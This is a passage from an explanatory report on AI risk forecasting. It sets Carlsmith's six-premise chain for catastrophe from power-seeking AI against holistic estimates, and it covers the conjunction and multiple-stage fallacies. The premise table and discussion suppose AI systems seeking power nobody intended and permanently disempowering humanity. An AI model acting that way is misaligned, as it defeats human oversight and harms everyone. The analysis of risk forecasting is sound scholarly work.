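# What a gap between a chained product and a holistic AI risk estimate can show about bias

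## The chained product, the holistic figure and the gap between them

People usually estimate the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe in one of two ways. Some break the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply. Others consider the outcome as a whole and give it a single probability. The same person can get very different numbers from the two methods, and a reader who sees both may suspect a bias, such as multiplication making the risk look too small or a detailed story making it look too large. But the gap is weak evidence of bias unless both numbers describe the same event, and often they do not.

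### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A has happened. Its definition is P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is above zero. Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) P(B|A), and doing the same again for a third event C gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) P(B|A) P(C|A and B)

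The rule extends to any number of steps and does not require the events to be independent. Independence is the special case in which P(B|A) equals P(B), so learning A does not change the probability of B. When events depend on one another, the conditional probabilities account for the dependence, and the product still equals the probability that all the events occur.

Suppose an island has a 10% chance of a storm tomorrow. A storm would have a 50% chance of grounding the island's flights, and a storm that grounded them would have an 80% chance of also stopping the ferry. The chance of all three is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80, or 4%. A traveller who instead used the chance that flights fail to leave on any given day of the year, about 7%, and the same figure for the ferry, would get 0.10 × 0.07 × 0.07, or roughly 0.05%, which is about eighty times too low. The error comes from using unconditional probabilities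 for events that share a cause, when the chain rule requires conditional ones.

A chained product is the result of such a multiplication, and the chain event is the outcome whose probability it estimates. In the AI case, the chain event is a catastrophe that happens with every step of the chain true.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out a chain of six premises about the period up to 2070. Other forecasters have since put their own numbers on these premises. The chain describes one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and humanity permanently loses control. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans to pursue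 objectives, and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would help them meet those objectives. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

| Premise | What it states | Probability, given all the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
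| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-Impact Failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
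| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to civilisation | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He makes every premise after Timelines conditional on the ones before it, and his reasoning reflects this. He puts High-Impact Failures at 65% because, if Incentives and Alignment Difficulty both hold, developers are probably building systems that are unsafe and tempting to use. The remaining 35% comes mainly from the hope that smaller accidents would prompt a response in time, that the systems' abilities and time horizons would be limited, and that companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid a mistake on that scale. The 40% for Disempowerment likewise assumes that the first four premises hold. Carlsmith thinks such a world would be in serious trouble, but he points out that a trillion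 dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of humans losing control.

These figures date from April 2021. In a talk to a Harvard student group in March 2022, Carlsmith said he had since raised his numbers, especially for the four premises from Incentives to Disempowerment, and was at "something above 10%", though he had not settled on exact values. A note he added to the report in May 2022 also gives more than 10%. Most recently, in a November 2025 post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that AI has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. That statement has no 2070 deadline and doesn't refer to the six premises, so it can't be treated as an update to the 5.1%.

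### The holistic figure and the gap

A holistic figure is a probability for the outcome that someone judges directly, without multiplying steps. The person may well think about the steps along the way. What makes the figure holistic is that the final number comes from an overall judgment and not from arithmetic. Dividing it by the chained product gives the gap:

gap = holistic figure / chained product

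A gap of 2 means that the holistic figure is twice the product, and a gap of 0.5 means that it is half.

A ratio shows large proportional differences between small probabilities that subtraction, though simpler, would hide. Suppose one forecaster has a product of 50% and a holistic figure of 55%, and another has 0.5% and 5.5%. Both pairs differ by five percentage points, but the gap is a factor of 1.1 for the first forecaster and 11 for the second. Expected losses rise in proportion to probability, so the factor of 11 matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

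A ratio also matches the way errors build up in a chain. If a forecaster sets each of six conditional probabilities a tenth below its proper value, the product comes out at 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%, of what it should be. A correct holistic figure would then give a gap of about 1.9, and it would do so whether the true probability was 40% or 0.4%. In percentage points the same mistake would be about 19 points in one case and a fifth of a point in the other. Carlsmith's revision shows how little movement per step this takes. Raising each of the four premises from Incentives to Disempowerment by 18% of its value, to about 94%, 47%, 77% and 47%, brings the product from 5.1% to about 10%. (Those four values are only an illustration, since Carlsmith gave none.)

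Because the gap is a ratio, the geometric mean or the median summarizes a group better than the ordinary average. Gaps of 4 and 0.25 are equally large disagreements in opposite directions, and their geometric mean is 1, but their ordinary average is above 2. Ratios of probabilities are also less useful near certainty. Going from 90% to 99% is a gap of only 1.1, although it cuts the chance of avoiding catastrophe from one in ten to one in a hundred. Comparing odds would work better there. This matters in practice, since Carlsmith mentioned in his talk that some reviewers of his report put the risk by 2070 at 70% or 80%. For risks of a few percent, the ratio of probabilities and the ratio of odds are nearly the same.

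### Why a coherent forecaster has a gap of 1

Call a forecaster coherent if all of that person's probabilities obey the rules of probability theory. Such a forecaster, judging the same event by both methods at the same time, must have a gap of exactly 1. To see why, replace each conditional probability in a three-step chain with its definition:

P(A) × P(A and B) / P(A) × P(A and B and C) / P(A and B)

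When the conditional probabilities are written as ratios, P(A) and P(A and B) cancel, leaving P(A and B and C). This is the probability of the chain event, which the forecaster also gives when judging that event directly. The result holds for a chain of any length, however strongly its steps depend on each other.

So if the gap is not 1, allowing for rounding, either at least one of the forecaster's numbers is mistaken or the two figures are about different things. A gap of 1 does not show that the numbers are right, because a forecaster can be consistent and wrong. When there is a mistake, the size of the gap does not show where it is. Carlsmith discusses the possible biases of long chains, including what the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, but adds that forecasting a conclusion directly can hide how many things have to go wrong together. The holistic figure is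 therefore a second estimate, and there is no special reason to treat it as the true value.

Carlsmith's appendix contains a small inconsistency of this sort. It restates the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to just under 4.6%. The short version leaves out the premise about strong incentives, so it covers everything the six-premise version covers and a little more. A coherent forecaster would therefore give it a probability of at least 5.1%. Carlsmith rounds both results to 5% and rightly treats differences of about half a percentage point as noise. When he put low and high values into the six premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. For someone whose views move that much, a gap of 2 might mean only that he answered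 the two questions on different days.

A chained product and a holistic figure may be estimates of different events, which is easy to overlook when the two questions are worded similarly. Carlsmith's 5.1% is for catastrophe by 2070, so a holistic figure with a later deadline, or with none, ought to be higher. The 5.1% also accounts for a 35% chance that APS systems don't become feasible by then. Someone asked how likely catastrophe is *if* such systems become feasible should leave that chance out, and on Carlsmith's numbers the answer would be 7.9% (the product divided by 0.65). That is about 1.5 times the original product, though nobody has made an error. The product also leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives dangerous power to particular people, because Carlsmith limits the argument to systems that seek power themselves. A holistic figure for "catastrophe from AI" would normally include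 them.

The dates of the estimates also matter. Dividing the "more than 10%" of 2022 by the 5.1% of 2021 gives a ratio of about 2, but that ratio reflects a change of mind over a year, so it isn't evidence about whether chained estimates are too low.

### Splitting the gap into two factors

Most holistic figures cover catastrophe by any route, including omitted routes, in which at least one premise of the chain is false. To separate the effect of these routes from that of a possible error, the forecaster also has to make a direct estimate of the chain event's probability. The gap then splits into two factors, one for each effect.

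(all routes / chained product) = (all routes / chain event judged directly) × (chain event judged directly / chained product)

The equation holds for any three numbers because the direct estimate for the chain event is the numerator of one ratio and the denominator of the other, so it cancels. The route ratio is the estimate for all routes divided by the direct estimate for the chain event. The same-event gap is the direct estimate for the chain event divided by the chained product. Omitted routes cannot affect the same-event gap, because both of its numbers are estimates for the chain event.

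A coherent forecaster's route ratio can be any number from 1 upwards. Every catastrophe either follows the chain or takes an omitted route, so the route ratio equals 1 plus the probability of the omitted routes divided by the probability of the chain event. A value below 1 would be a contradiction, since the chain event is one of the ways in which catastrophe can happen. A value of 3 means that the forecaster thinks omitted routes are twice as likely as the chain event. That opinion may be mistaken, but the ratio alone is no reason to think so. The same-event gap, however, must be 1 for a coherent forecaster. Of the two factors, only the same-event gap can therefore reveal a bias in the chain or in the direct judgment, and the overall gap can do so only to the extent that it results from the same-event gap.

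Four invented forecasters show how much the overall gap can conceal. Each has a chained product of 4%.

| Forecaster | Chain event, judged directly | Catastrophe by any route | Route ratio | Same-event gap | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4% | 12% | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 12% | 12% | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Chloe | 6% | 12% | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Dev | 2% | 4% | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Someone who sees only the product and the figure for all routes cannot tell Ana, Ben and Chloe apart. Ana is consistent and puts 8 percentage points on routes that the chain leaves out. Ben sees no omitted routes worth counting, so he has given two incompatible probabilities for one event, 4% and 12%. Chloe's threefold gap comes partly from omitted routes and partly from inconsistency. Dev is also inconsistent, even though his product and his figure for all routes are equal, an overall gap of 1. He judges the chain event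 to be half as likely as his own product implies, and his allowance for omitted routes happens to make up the difference.

Carlsmith's published figures are not enough to fill in a row of this table. For 2021 there is a chained product and a suggestion that he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios outside the premises, but no separate direct estimate of the chain event. For 2022 there is a direct estimate, because when asked after his talk how likely it was that all six premises were true, he answered that his credence was above 10%. But there are no new values for the premises, so there is no product to divide it by. His May 2022 note also applies "more than 10%" to two different events. In one place it refers to scenarios in which all six premises hold, and in another to existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which is a slightly wider event.

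## What the direction of the gap would show, and what that assumes

The multiple-stage fallacy and the conjunction fallacy both put someone's holistic figure above their chained product. The first, named by Yudkowsky, is the error of making a risk look too small by multiplying steps. The second, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s, inflated people's direct judgments in the classic experiments. People tend to suspect the multiple-stage fallacy when the holistic figure is higher, which fits, but they mistakenly cite the conjunction fallacy when it is lower, because they suspect that a detailed story made the steps look too likely.

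### Experiments on the conjunction fallacy

A conjunction, in which several events all happen, can't be more probable than any one of those events, because whenever A and B both happen, A happens. Judging it more probable anyway is the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems of this kind. The best known describes Linda, an outspoken woman who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

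Some students might have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman therefore had another 119 students rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives less reason for that reading, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. The share fell to 57% when the plain statement became "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and to 56% when students had to pick a statement to bet on. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on the rating scale. Tversky and Kahneman argue that the error occurs because Linda resembles a feminist far more than she resembles a bank teller, and people judge how well a description fits when they should judge how many possibilities it covers.

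They found the same pattern in forecasts. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland that year. The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, so the extra condition more than tripled the estimate. The effect was smaller for two other outcomes, the flood judged by students and the fall in oil use.

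| Outcome alone | Estimate | Outcome with a cause added | Estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Soviet Union invades Poland, and relations end | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% | 1.6 |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 | 3.1% | 1.4 |

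Each person saw only one version, so nobody in the first group could have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", as Yudkowsky points out in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*. For the same reason, no individual forecaster gave contradictory answers, although the two groups' averages can't both be right. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. The first probability is higher, and it pulls up the estimate for the pair.

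Small changes to a question can remove much of the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second, narrower group. Asking first for the percentage over 55 cut this to 31%. Asking for numbers of men out of 100 cut it to 25%, and making both changes cut it to 11%. A forecaster who fills in a chain before judging the whole has also thought about the parts, which may reduce the error in a similar way. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make the mistake in ordinary forecasting.

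People also overestimate conjunctions without a persuasive story. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between bets on drawing coloured marbles. One bet won if a single marble drawn from a half-red bag was red, a 50% chance. Most people preferred a bet that won if seven draws in a row were red from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble put back each time, although the chance of that is 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48%. They also preferred the 50% bet to one that won if at least one of seven draws was red from a bag that was 10% red, a 52% chance. Bar-Hillel concluded that people's probability for a compound event is pulled towards the probabilities of its components, which makes "all of these" seem too likely and "at least one of these" seem too unlikely.

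These choices show the direction of the error but little about its size, since overrating the seven draws by three percentage points would be enough to produce them. In an experiment by Paul Slovic, which Fischhoff (1985) describes in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, people were much keener to bet on four events that all had to happen than on one event with the same overall probability. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, compared repeated events with unique ones, and causally linked events with unlinked ones. People used different strategies in different situations, but every strategy led to overestimates.

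### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky is concerned with estimates that come out too low. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (March 2016), he described people who list stages that must happen for an event to occur, give each stage a probability, and multiply the probabilities to get a small number. He had earlier called this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy" because such people often defend the small number by warning against the conjunction fallacy.

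His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. In a passage that HotAir reprinted in *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver explained that a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages gives Trump a 2% chance overall (the exact product is 1.6%). Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the stages as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's chain implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 74%.

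Yudkowsky describes three mistakes that can make a chained product too low. The most important, in his view, is multiplying probabilities that are not properly conditional on the earlier stages. He suspects that Silver pictured the spring of 2016 as it looked from the summer of 2015, instead of a world in which Trump had already been winning for months, and he thinks that even people who know they should condition on earlier stages rarely adjust far enough. The second mistake is treating every stage as necessary when the outcome could also come about in other ways. The third is habitually choosing probabilities near the middle of the scale, so that adding stages drives the product towards zero, which gives a motivated sceptic a reason to add more.

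Choosing middling numbers lowers the product more in longer chains. Two equally likely stages need about 86% each to have a 74% chance together, and six need about 95% each. Someone who thinks it overconfident to go above 90% on any one stage can't give a six-stage outcome more than 53%. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the markets' 74%, which must have meant something like 90% for accumulating enough delegates and 80% for then winning the convention. He thinks those numbers would have sounded overconfident from anyone without a market price to point to.

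Silver's forecast is weaker evidence than this account suggests. His implied 25% was an average over all the ways in which Trump might have passed four stages, including narrow and disputed ones, while the market price in March reflected how he had passed them. Some of the difference between 25% and 74% may therefore be new information. Correcting the last two stages would also have left the original forecast low. Multiplying 50% for each of the first four stages by 74% gives 4.6%, three times Silver's product. Silver wrote in May 2016, in a post quoted in a MetaFilter thread, *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. To reach 10% or 15%, he would have needed 68% to 73% at every stage. Arbital's article also allows that a low starting probability may have been reasonable, since Trump's nomination surprised many people.

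There was also no gap in Silver's opinions. He wrote that Trump was "almost certainly doomed, sooner or later", so his overall judgment agreed with his multiplication. The example shows a chain that gave a low probability to something that then happened, but it doesn't show that a forecaster's holistic figure was better than his product. Yudkowsky also chose the example when Trump was already the favourite.

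Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that someone frozen after death is later revived. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. His probabilities had been conditional, as a footnote to the original post explained, so his figure for his cryonics organisation failing already assumed that society had not collapsed. He had included only revival by brain scanning because he thought no other route mattered, and he put the main alternative, physical revival, below 0.1%. His early version did have a problem with middling numbers, since its "other reasons" for failure added up to 75%, but he had corrected this. He also wasn't a motivated sceptic, as he had set a threshold for signing up before building the model and would have signed up if the result had cleared it. Kaufman did accept, as a real weakness of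 the method, that it is very hard to imagine several surprising steps having happened and to take in what they would imply.

Kaufman thinks the method is generally useful. Businesses use it to estimate, step by step, how many website visitors will become customers, and he says this works much better than guessing the final rate directly. That evidence doesn't transfer well to a unique catastrophe, because a business can measure each step on thousands of people. A commenter on a repost of Yudkowsky's essay recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a long-running forecasting tournament, used stages all the time and that nobody considered those forecasters inaccurate. Kaufman also objected that two examples are too few to tell whether the approach usually helps or hurts.

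Some of Yudkowsky's readers reply that the chain rule is true, so multiplying can't be a fallacy. They are right about the arithmetic, and the three mistakes Yudkowsky describes are consistent with it. Two of them concern the numbers being multiplied, and the third, overlooking other ways to reach the outcome, concerns which event the product is the probability of. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" encourages people to dismiss an estimate merely because it has stages, when they should be identifying a stage that is unnecessary or whose probability is too low. This report uses "decomposition underestimation" to mean the tendency of a chained product to come out below the true probability. Whether chains of AI premises have that tendency is an empirical question.

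### When the holistic figure is higher

Discussions of Carlsmith's report contain several versions of the claim that his chain came out too low. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* initially guessed that the multiple-stage fallacy explained why his own overall probability differed from Carlsmith's. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave his own probabilities for the three premises of Carlsmith's shortened argument. He put them at 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%. He wrote that these numbers seemed "a bit too low" to him, probably because he hadn't accounted properly for the multi-stage fallacy and because he saw some chance of catastrophe from scenarios that didn't quite fit the premises.

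To get from a higher holistic figure to the conclusion that the chain is too low, a reader has to assume four things:

1. Both figures are for the same event.
2. The forecaster formed the holistic figure independently of the product.
3. The holistic figure is the less biased of the two.
4. The gap is larger than ordinary noise in the two estimates.

The first of these is a problem for Soares's comment, because scenarios outside the premises would make his overall figure higher than 77% even if his three probabilities were correct. He gives no separate number for those scenarios, so we can't tell how much of his discomfort is left for the multi-stage fallacy to explain.

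Independence fails most obviously when someone computes the product and then adjusts it slightly to get a "holistic" figure, because anchoring (the pull of a number already seen or computed) keeps the two close together. A forecaster who has read about the multiple-stage fallacy may instead widen the gap by raising the holistic figure, because products are supposed to be too low. That gap would result from the belief that chains underestimate, so citing it as evidence for the belief would be circular. Soares may have felt that 77% was low before he thought of the fallacy, or he may have felt it because of the fallacy.

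The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the holistic figure is less biased, and taking that figure as the standard means deciding beforehand that the product is the faulty number. There are reasons to believe the assumption in particular cases. Someone may have evidence about the overall outcome that doesn't fit neatly into any step, or the steps may lead people to think about the problem badly. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, worried that Carlsmith's way of dividing up the risk pushes him, his reviewers and his readers towards low estimates. But Bar-Hillel's and Beyth-Marom's results are a reason to doubt direct judgments of conjunctions.

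Suppose noise typically puts each of six conditional probabilities off by a factor of 1.2, with no tendency towards either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.6 (1.2 to the power of the square root of six). If one mood or assumption shifts all six in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of about 3 (1.2 to the sixth power). The holistic estimate has noise of its own. One person's gap of 2 is therefore poor evidence of a consistent tendency. Averaging the logarithms of many people's gaps reduces the noise that differs from person to person, but it doesn't show that the figures were for the same event, that they were independent or that the holistic ones were better.

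### When the holistic figure is lower

If the holistic estimate is below the product, one could draw the opposite conclusion, that the conjunction fallacy inflated the product because a detailed story made the chain look too likely. This inference needs the same four assumptions.

Omitted routes can't explain a holistic estimate below the chained product, because they only add to the probability of catastrophe. A forecaster who gives catastrophe by any route a lower probability than the chained product is inconsistent, even if they never judged the chain event separately. But the comparison can mislead if the two estimates have different conditions or deadlines. For example, dividing Carlsmith's 5.1% by the 7.9% that applies if APS systems become feasible by 2070 gives a gap of 0.65, even if neither number is wrong.

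Independence can also fail in the same circular way as before, because a forecaster who worries about detailed stories may lower the holistic figure to allow for them. The reader again has to assume that the holistic figure is the better one and that the difference is more than noise.

Even if all four assumptions hold, they show only that the product is too high. To blame a story, we must also assume that it raised the probabilities given to the individual steps. It could do so, because once a reader has imagined developers racing to deploy systems they can't control, a disaster may seem almost certain to follow. Tversky and Kahneman also cite their own earlier work, in which a strong causal link biased people's conditional probabilities. But the Linda and Poland experiments measured direct judgments of a combination, not of the separate steps in a chain.

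Step probabilities can also be too high for reasons unrelated to stories. The habit of choosing middling numbers, which Yudkowsky blames for low products, raises any step whose correct probability is well below the middle. If the correct probability for each of three steps is 10% and a cautious forecaster gives each 20%, the product is 0.8% when it should be 0.1%. The habit can therefore lower or raise a product, depending on the correct step probabilities.

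### One gap and two possible errors

Let p be the probability that the chain event deserves on the available evidence. Suppose the direct judgment of that event equals p times an error factor h, and the chained product equals p times an error factor c. A factor of 1 means no error, a factor of 2 means that the figure is twice what it should be, and a factor of 0.5 means that it is half. Dividing one figure by the other removes p:

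gap = (p × h) / (p × c) = h / c

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

log gap = log h − log c

The logarithm of the gap equals the error in the holistic figure minus the error in the product. Only the gap is known, so infinitely many pairs of errors fit it. A gap of 3, for example, has a natural logarithm of 1.10. It could come from a correct holistic figure and a product at a third of its proper value (0 − (−1.10)), or from a holistic figure three times too high and a correct product (1.10 − 0). It could also come from a holistic figure twice too high and a product at two-thirds of its proper value (0.69 − (−0.41)).

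The table gives some of the possibilities when the right probability for the chain event is 6%. Both figures in every row are for that event.

| What has happened | Holistic figure | Chained product | Gap | The product is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The steps are too low | 6% | 2% | 3 | too low |
| A vivid story inflates the direct judgment | 18% | 6% | 3 | right |
| Both figures are too high, the holistic one more so | 36% | 12% | 3 | too high |
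| Both figures are too low, the product more so | 3% | 1% | 3 | too low |
| A story inflates the steps | 6% | 18% | 1/3 | too high |
| The direct judgment is too low | 2% | 6% | 1/3 | right |
| Both figures are too low, the holistic one more so | 1% | 3% | 1/3 | too low |
| A story inflates both figures equally | 18% | 18% | 1 | too high |

A gap of 3 can occur whether the product is too low, right or too high, and so can a gap of a third. The last row shows that an error common to both figures cannot be detected from the gap. If someone is generally too pessimistic or too relaxed about AI, and this affects the steps and the overall judgment to the same degree, the gap will be 1.

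A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* noted that if he gives a detailed event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it, he knows something is wrong but not whether the detailed estimate is too high or the broad one too low. In the Poland experiment, 0.47% for the invasion and suspension might have been far too high, or 0.14% for the suspension alone might have been too low because few forecasters had thought of Poland. To find the error, he would need outside information about at least one of the estimates.

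### The strict test for the conjunction fallacy

Laboratory studies provide some outside evidence about direct judgments, and it mostly suggests that they are too high when the event is a conjunction. Tversky and Kahneman report that earlier studies compared people's direct estimates of P(A and B) with the two-step chained product P(B) × P(A|B). The direct estimates were generally higher, so the gap, as defined here, was above 1. The researchers attributed this to overestimation of the conjunction, but a reader who took a gap above 1 as a sign of decomposition underestimation would have concluded that the products were too low.

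A direct estimate above the product still does not prove the conjunction fallacy. In the strict sense, someone commits the fallacy by judging "A and B" more probable than A or than B, which involves no multiplication. Tversky and Kahneman describe the multiplication rule as "strictly stronger" than the conjunction rule. Anyone who satisfies the multiplication rule also satisfies the conjunction rule, but someone can satisfy the conjunction rule and still break the multiplication rule.

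A same-event gap above 1 shows that a forecaster's estimates are inconsistent, but not that the forecaster committed the conjunction fallacy. Carlsmith's six premises illustrate the difference. His lowest conditional probability is 40%, and the probability of the chain event can't exceed that, because multiplying by the other five probabilities can't raise it. Suppose someone accepted all his numbers, whose product is 5.1%, and then judged the chain event directly at 39%. That estimate would be 7.6 times the product, yet still lower than each of the six figures in the chain.

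Fischhoff's experiments show that people fall between the two rules. He showed people sets of three spinners, each with a black sector, and asked for the probability that all three arrows would stop in the black. The correct answers were 0.2%, 1.6% or 12.5%, depending on the set. In other versions, he replaced the spinners with a lottery or the risks from a hazardous waste site. Fewer than half of the participants consistently gave the combination a probability no higher than that of its least likely part. Even those participants tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities.

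Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured both kinds of error against known probabilities. In their study, 29 University of Basel students learned the contents of five boxes of marbles by watching draws, then estimated the chances of single draws and of pairs. The students overestimated single draws by 3 or 4 percentage points and pairs by 17 or 18. About half of their estimates for pairs broke the conjunction rule. More experience with the boxes helped them rank the pairs by likelihood but hardly reduced the overestimation. Students who answered repeated questions less consistently did not break the rule noticeably more often, so random variation is an unlikely explanation.

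Most of these students' answers fitted a weighted average of the two probabilities better than a product. Nilsson and colleagues used a weight of 0.8 on the lower probability. With that weight, chances of 50% and 80% combine to 56%, while the correct product is 40%. Someone who judges this way has a gap of 1.4 even if both step probabilities and the multiplication are correct. The overestimation shrank in a second experiment, in which the researchers gave people memory aids for the single probabilities. People may therefore have smaller gaps if they can see their step probabilities when they judge the whole.

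Carrying these percentages over to AI forecasts would be a mistake. The marble and spinner experiments use independent events with known probabilities, so the product of the steps is correct by design. In a chain about AI, the steps depend on each other and nobody knows their correct probabilities, so a gap above 1 could come from the averaging habit, from badly judged steps, or from both.

For AI forecasts, the strict test would compare a direct estimate of the chain event with a direct estimate of a broader event that includes it, such as the first three premises being true or catastrophe by any route. A forecaster who gave the chain event 12% and catastrophe by any route 8% would fail the test, whatever the chained product was. That failure wouldn't show whether the narrower estimate was too high or the broader one too low.

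The chained product always obeys the conjunction rule, because multiplying by a probability can't make a number larger. If a story raised each of Carlsmith's conditional probabilities to 95%, the product would be about 74%, which is very high but still consistent with the rule. The test can therefore show that a story has inflated a direct judgment, but not that it has inflated the individual steps of a chain.

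## Routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out

Even an unbiased forecaster's holistic estimate can be higher than the chained product, because it includes routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out. The size of this gap depends on how much of the total risk the chain covers.

### The chain's share of the risk

A chained product is only a lower bound on the total risk, even if every conditional probability in it is right, because catastrophe can also happen in ways the chain leaves out.

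Let s be the chain's share of the risk, meaning P(chain event) divided by P(catastrophe). A forecaster who makes no errors, and whose holistic figure covers all routes, will then have

gap = P(catastrophe) / P(chain event) = 1/s

This is the route ratio from earlier, written in terms of the chain's share, s. A chain that covers 90% of the risk gives a gap of 1.1, one that covers half gives 2, and one that covers a fifth gives 5. Multiplying the overall gap by s gives the same-event gap, which omitted routes can't explain. If a forecaster has an overall gap of 3 and thinks the chain covers 80% of the risk, the same-event gap is 2.4.

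Longer chains tend to cover less of the risk. By the chain rule, the share of the risk that a chain covers, s, is the product of the probabilities that each premise holds, given that a catastrophe happens and the earlier premises hold. If each of six premises holds in 95% of such cases, the chain covers 74% of the risk and the gap is about 1.4. At 90% for each premise, it covers 53% and the gap is 1.9. A premise's effect on s depends on how often it holds when catastrophe happens, which can be very different from how likely it is beforehand. Carlsmith gives Disempowerment only a 40% chance, but that premise excludes almost none of the risk because almost every catastrophe from power-seeking AI would include it.

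### Estimates of the omitted share

Carlsmith calls estimates based on his premises "lower bounds" and says he would add "a percentage point or two" for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all of them. That would raise his estimate from 5% to 6% or 7%, which is 1.2 to 1.4 times the chained product, so the chain would cover 71% to 83% of the risk. He describes the adjustment as especially unprincipled, and it is no larger than the day-to-day movement in his central estimate.

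He gives three examples of omitted routes. Developers might build APS systems without strong incentives, perhaps out of scientific curiosity, in which case the Incentives premise would be false. Systems that don't meet the definition of APS might seek power anyway. Someone might also unintentionally deploy a misaligned system that wasn't even superficially attractive to deploy. That could lead to catastrophe even if the Alignment Difficulty premise were false, because the premise requires dangerous systems that people would be tempted to use.

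Unintentional deployment was also Soares's main example when Carlsmith asked which scenarios he had in mind. He added a general category of "weird and surprising violations" of some clause in the premises. That category is hard to quantify because nobody can list surprises in advance, but there are many ways to fall just outside a definition with many clauses. Carlsmith answered that nearly any story of this kind of catastrophe implies the last three premises and that the Timelines premise is close to a requirement. He thought the most likely exceptions were weaker incentives and cases in which "alignment is easy but we mess up anyway". He did not think such scenarios made up anything close to half of the risk. If they made up exactly half, the gap would be a factor of 2.

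In 2025 a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that AI could easily take over without strong incentives to build APS systems, and that Carlsmith's estimate therefore suffers from the multiple-stage fallacy. The commenter put the probability of strong incentives at 90%, and on reflection at perhaps 95%. If catastrophe is equally likely with and without strong incentives, leaving out the cases without them removes only 5% to 10% of the risk, which would produce a gap of at most a factor of 1.11. The gap would be larger only if catastrophe were more likely without strong incentives than with them, which the commenter didn't suggest.

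Lifland's probabilities for the six premises were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He put the probability of any existential catastrophe from AI, whether or not it met the premises, at about 35% to 40%. The chain therefore covers 75% to 86% of his total, and the gap is a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. This range is close to Carlsmith's, although Lifland's product is six times as high.

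The two ranges cover slightly different risks, however. Carlsmith adds points only for other routes to a power-seeking catastrophe. He excludes cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people and cases in which misaligned systems destroy humanity's future without seeking power. Lifland's 35% to 40% includes both, so the chain must account for at least 75% to 86% of the risk he assigns to power-seeking AI alone.

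### Other kinds of catastrophe

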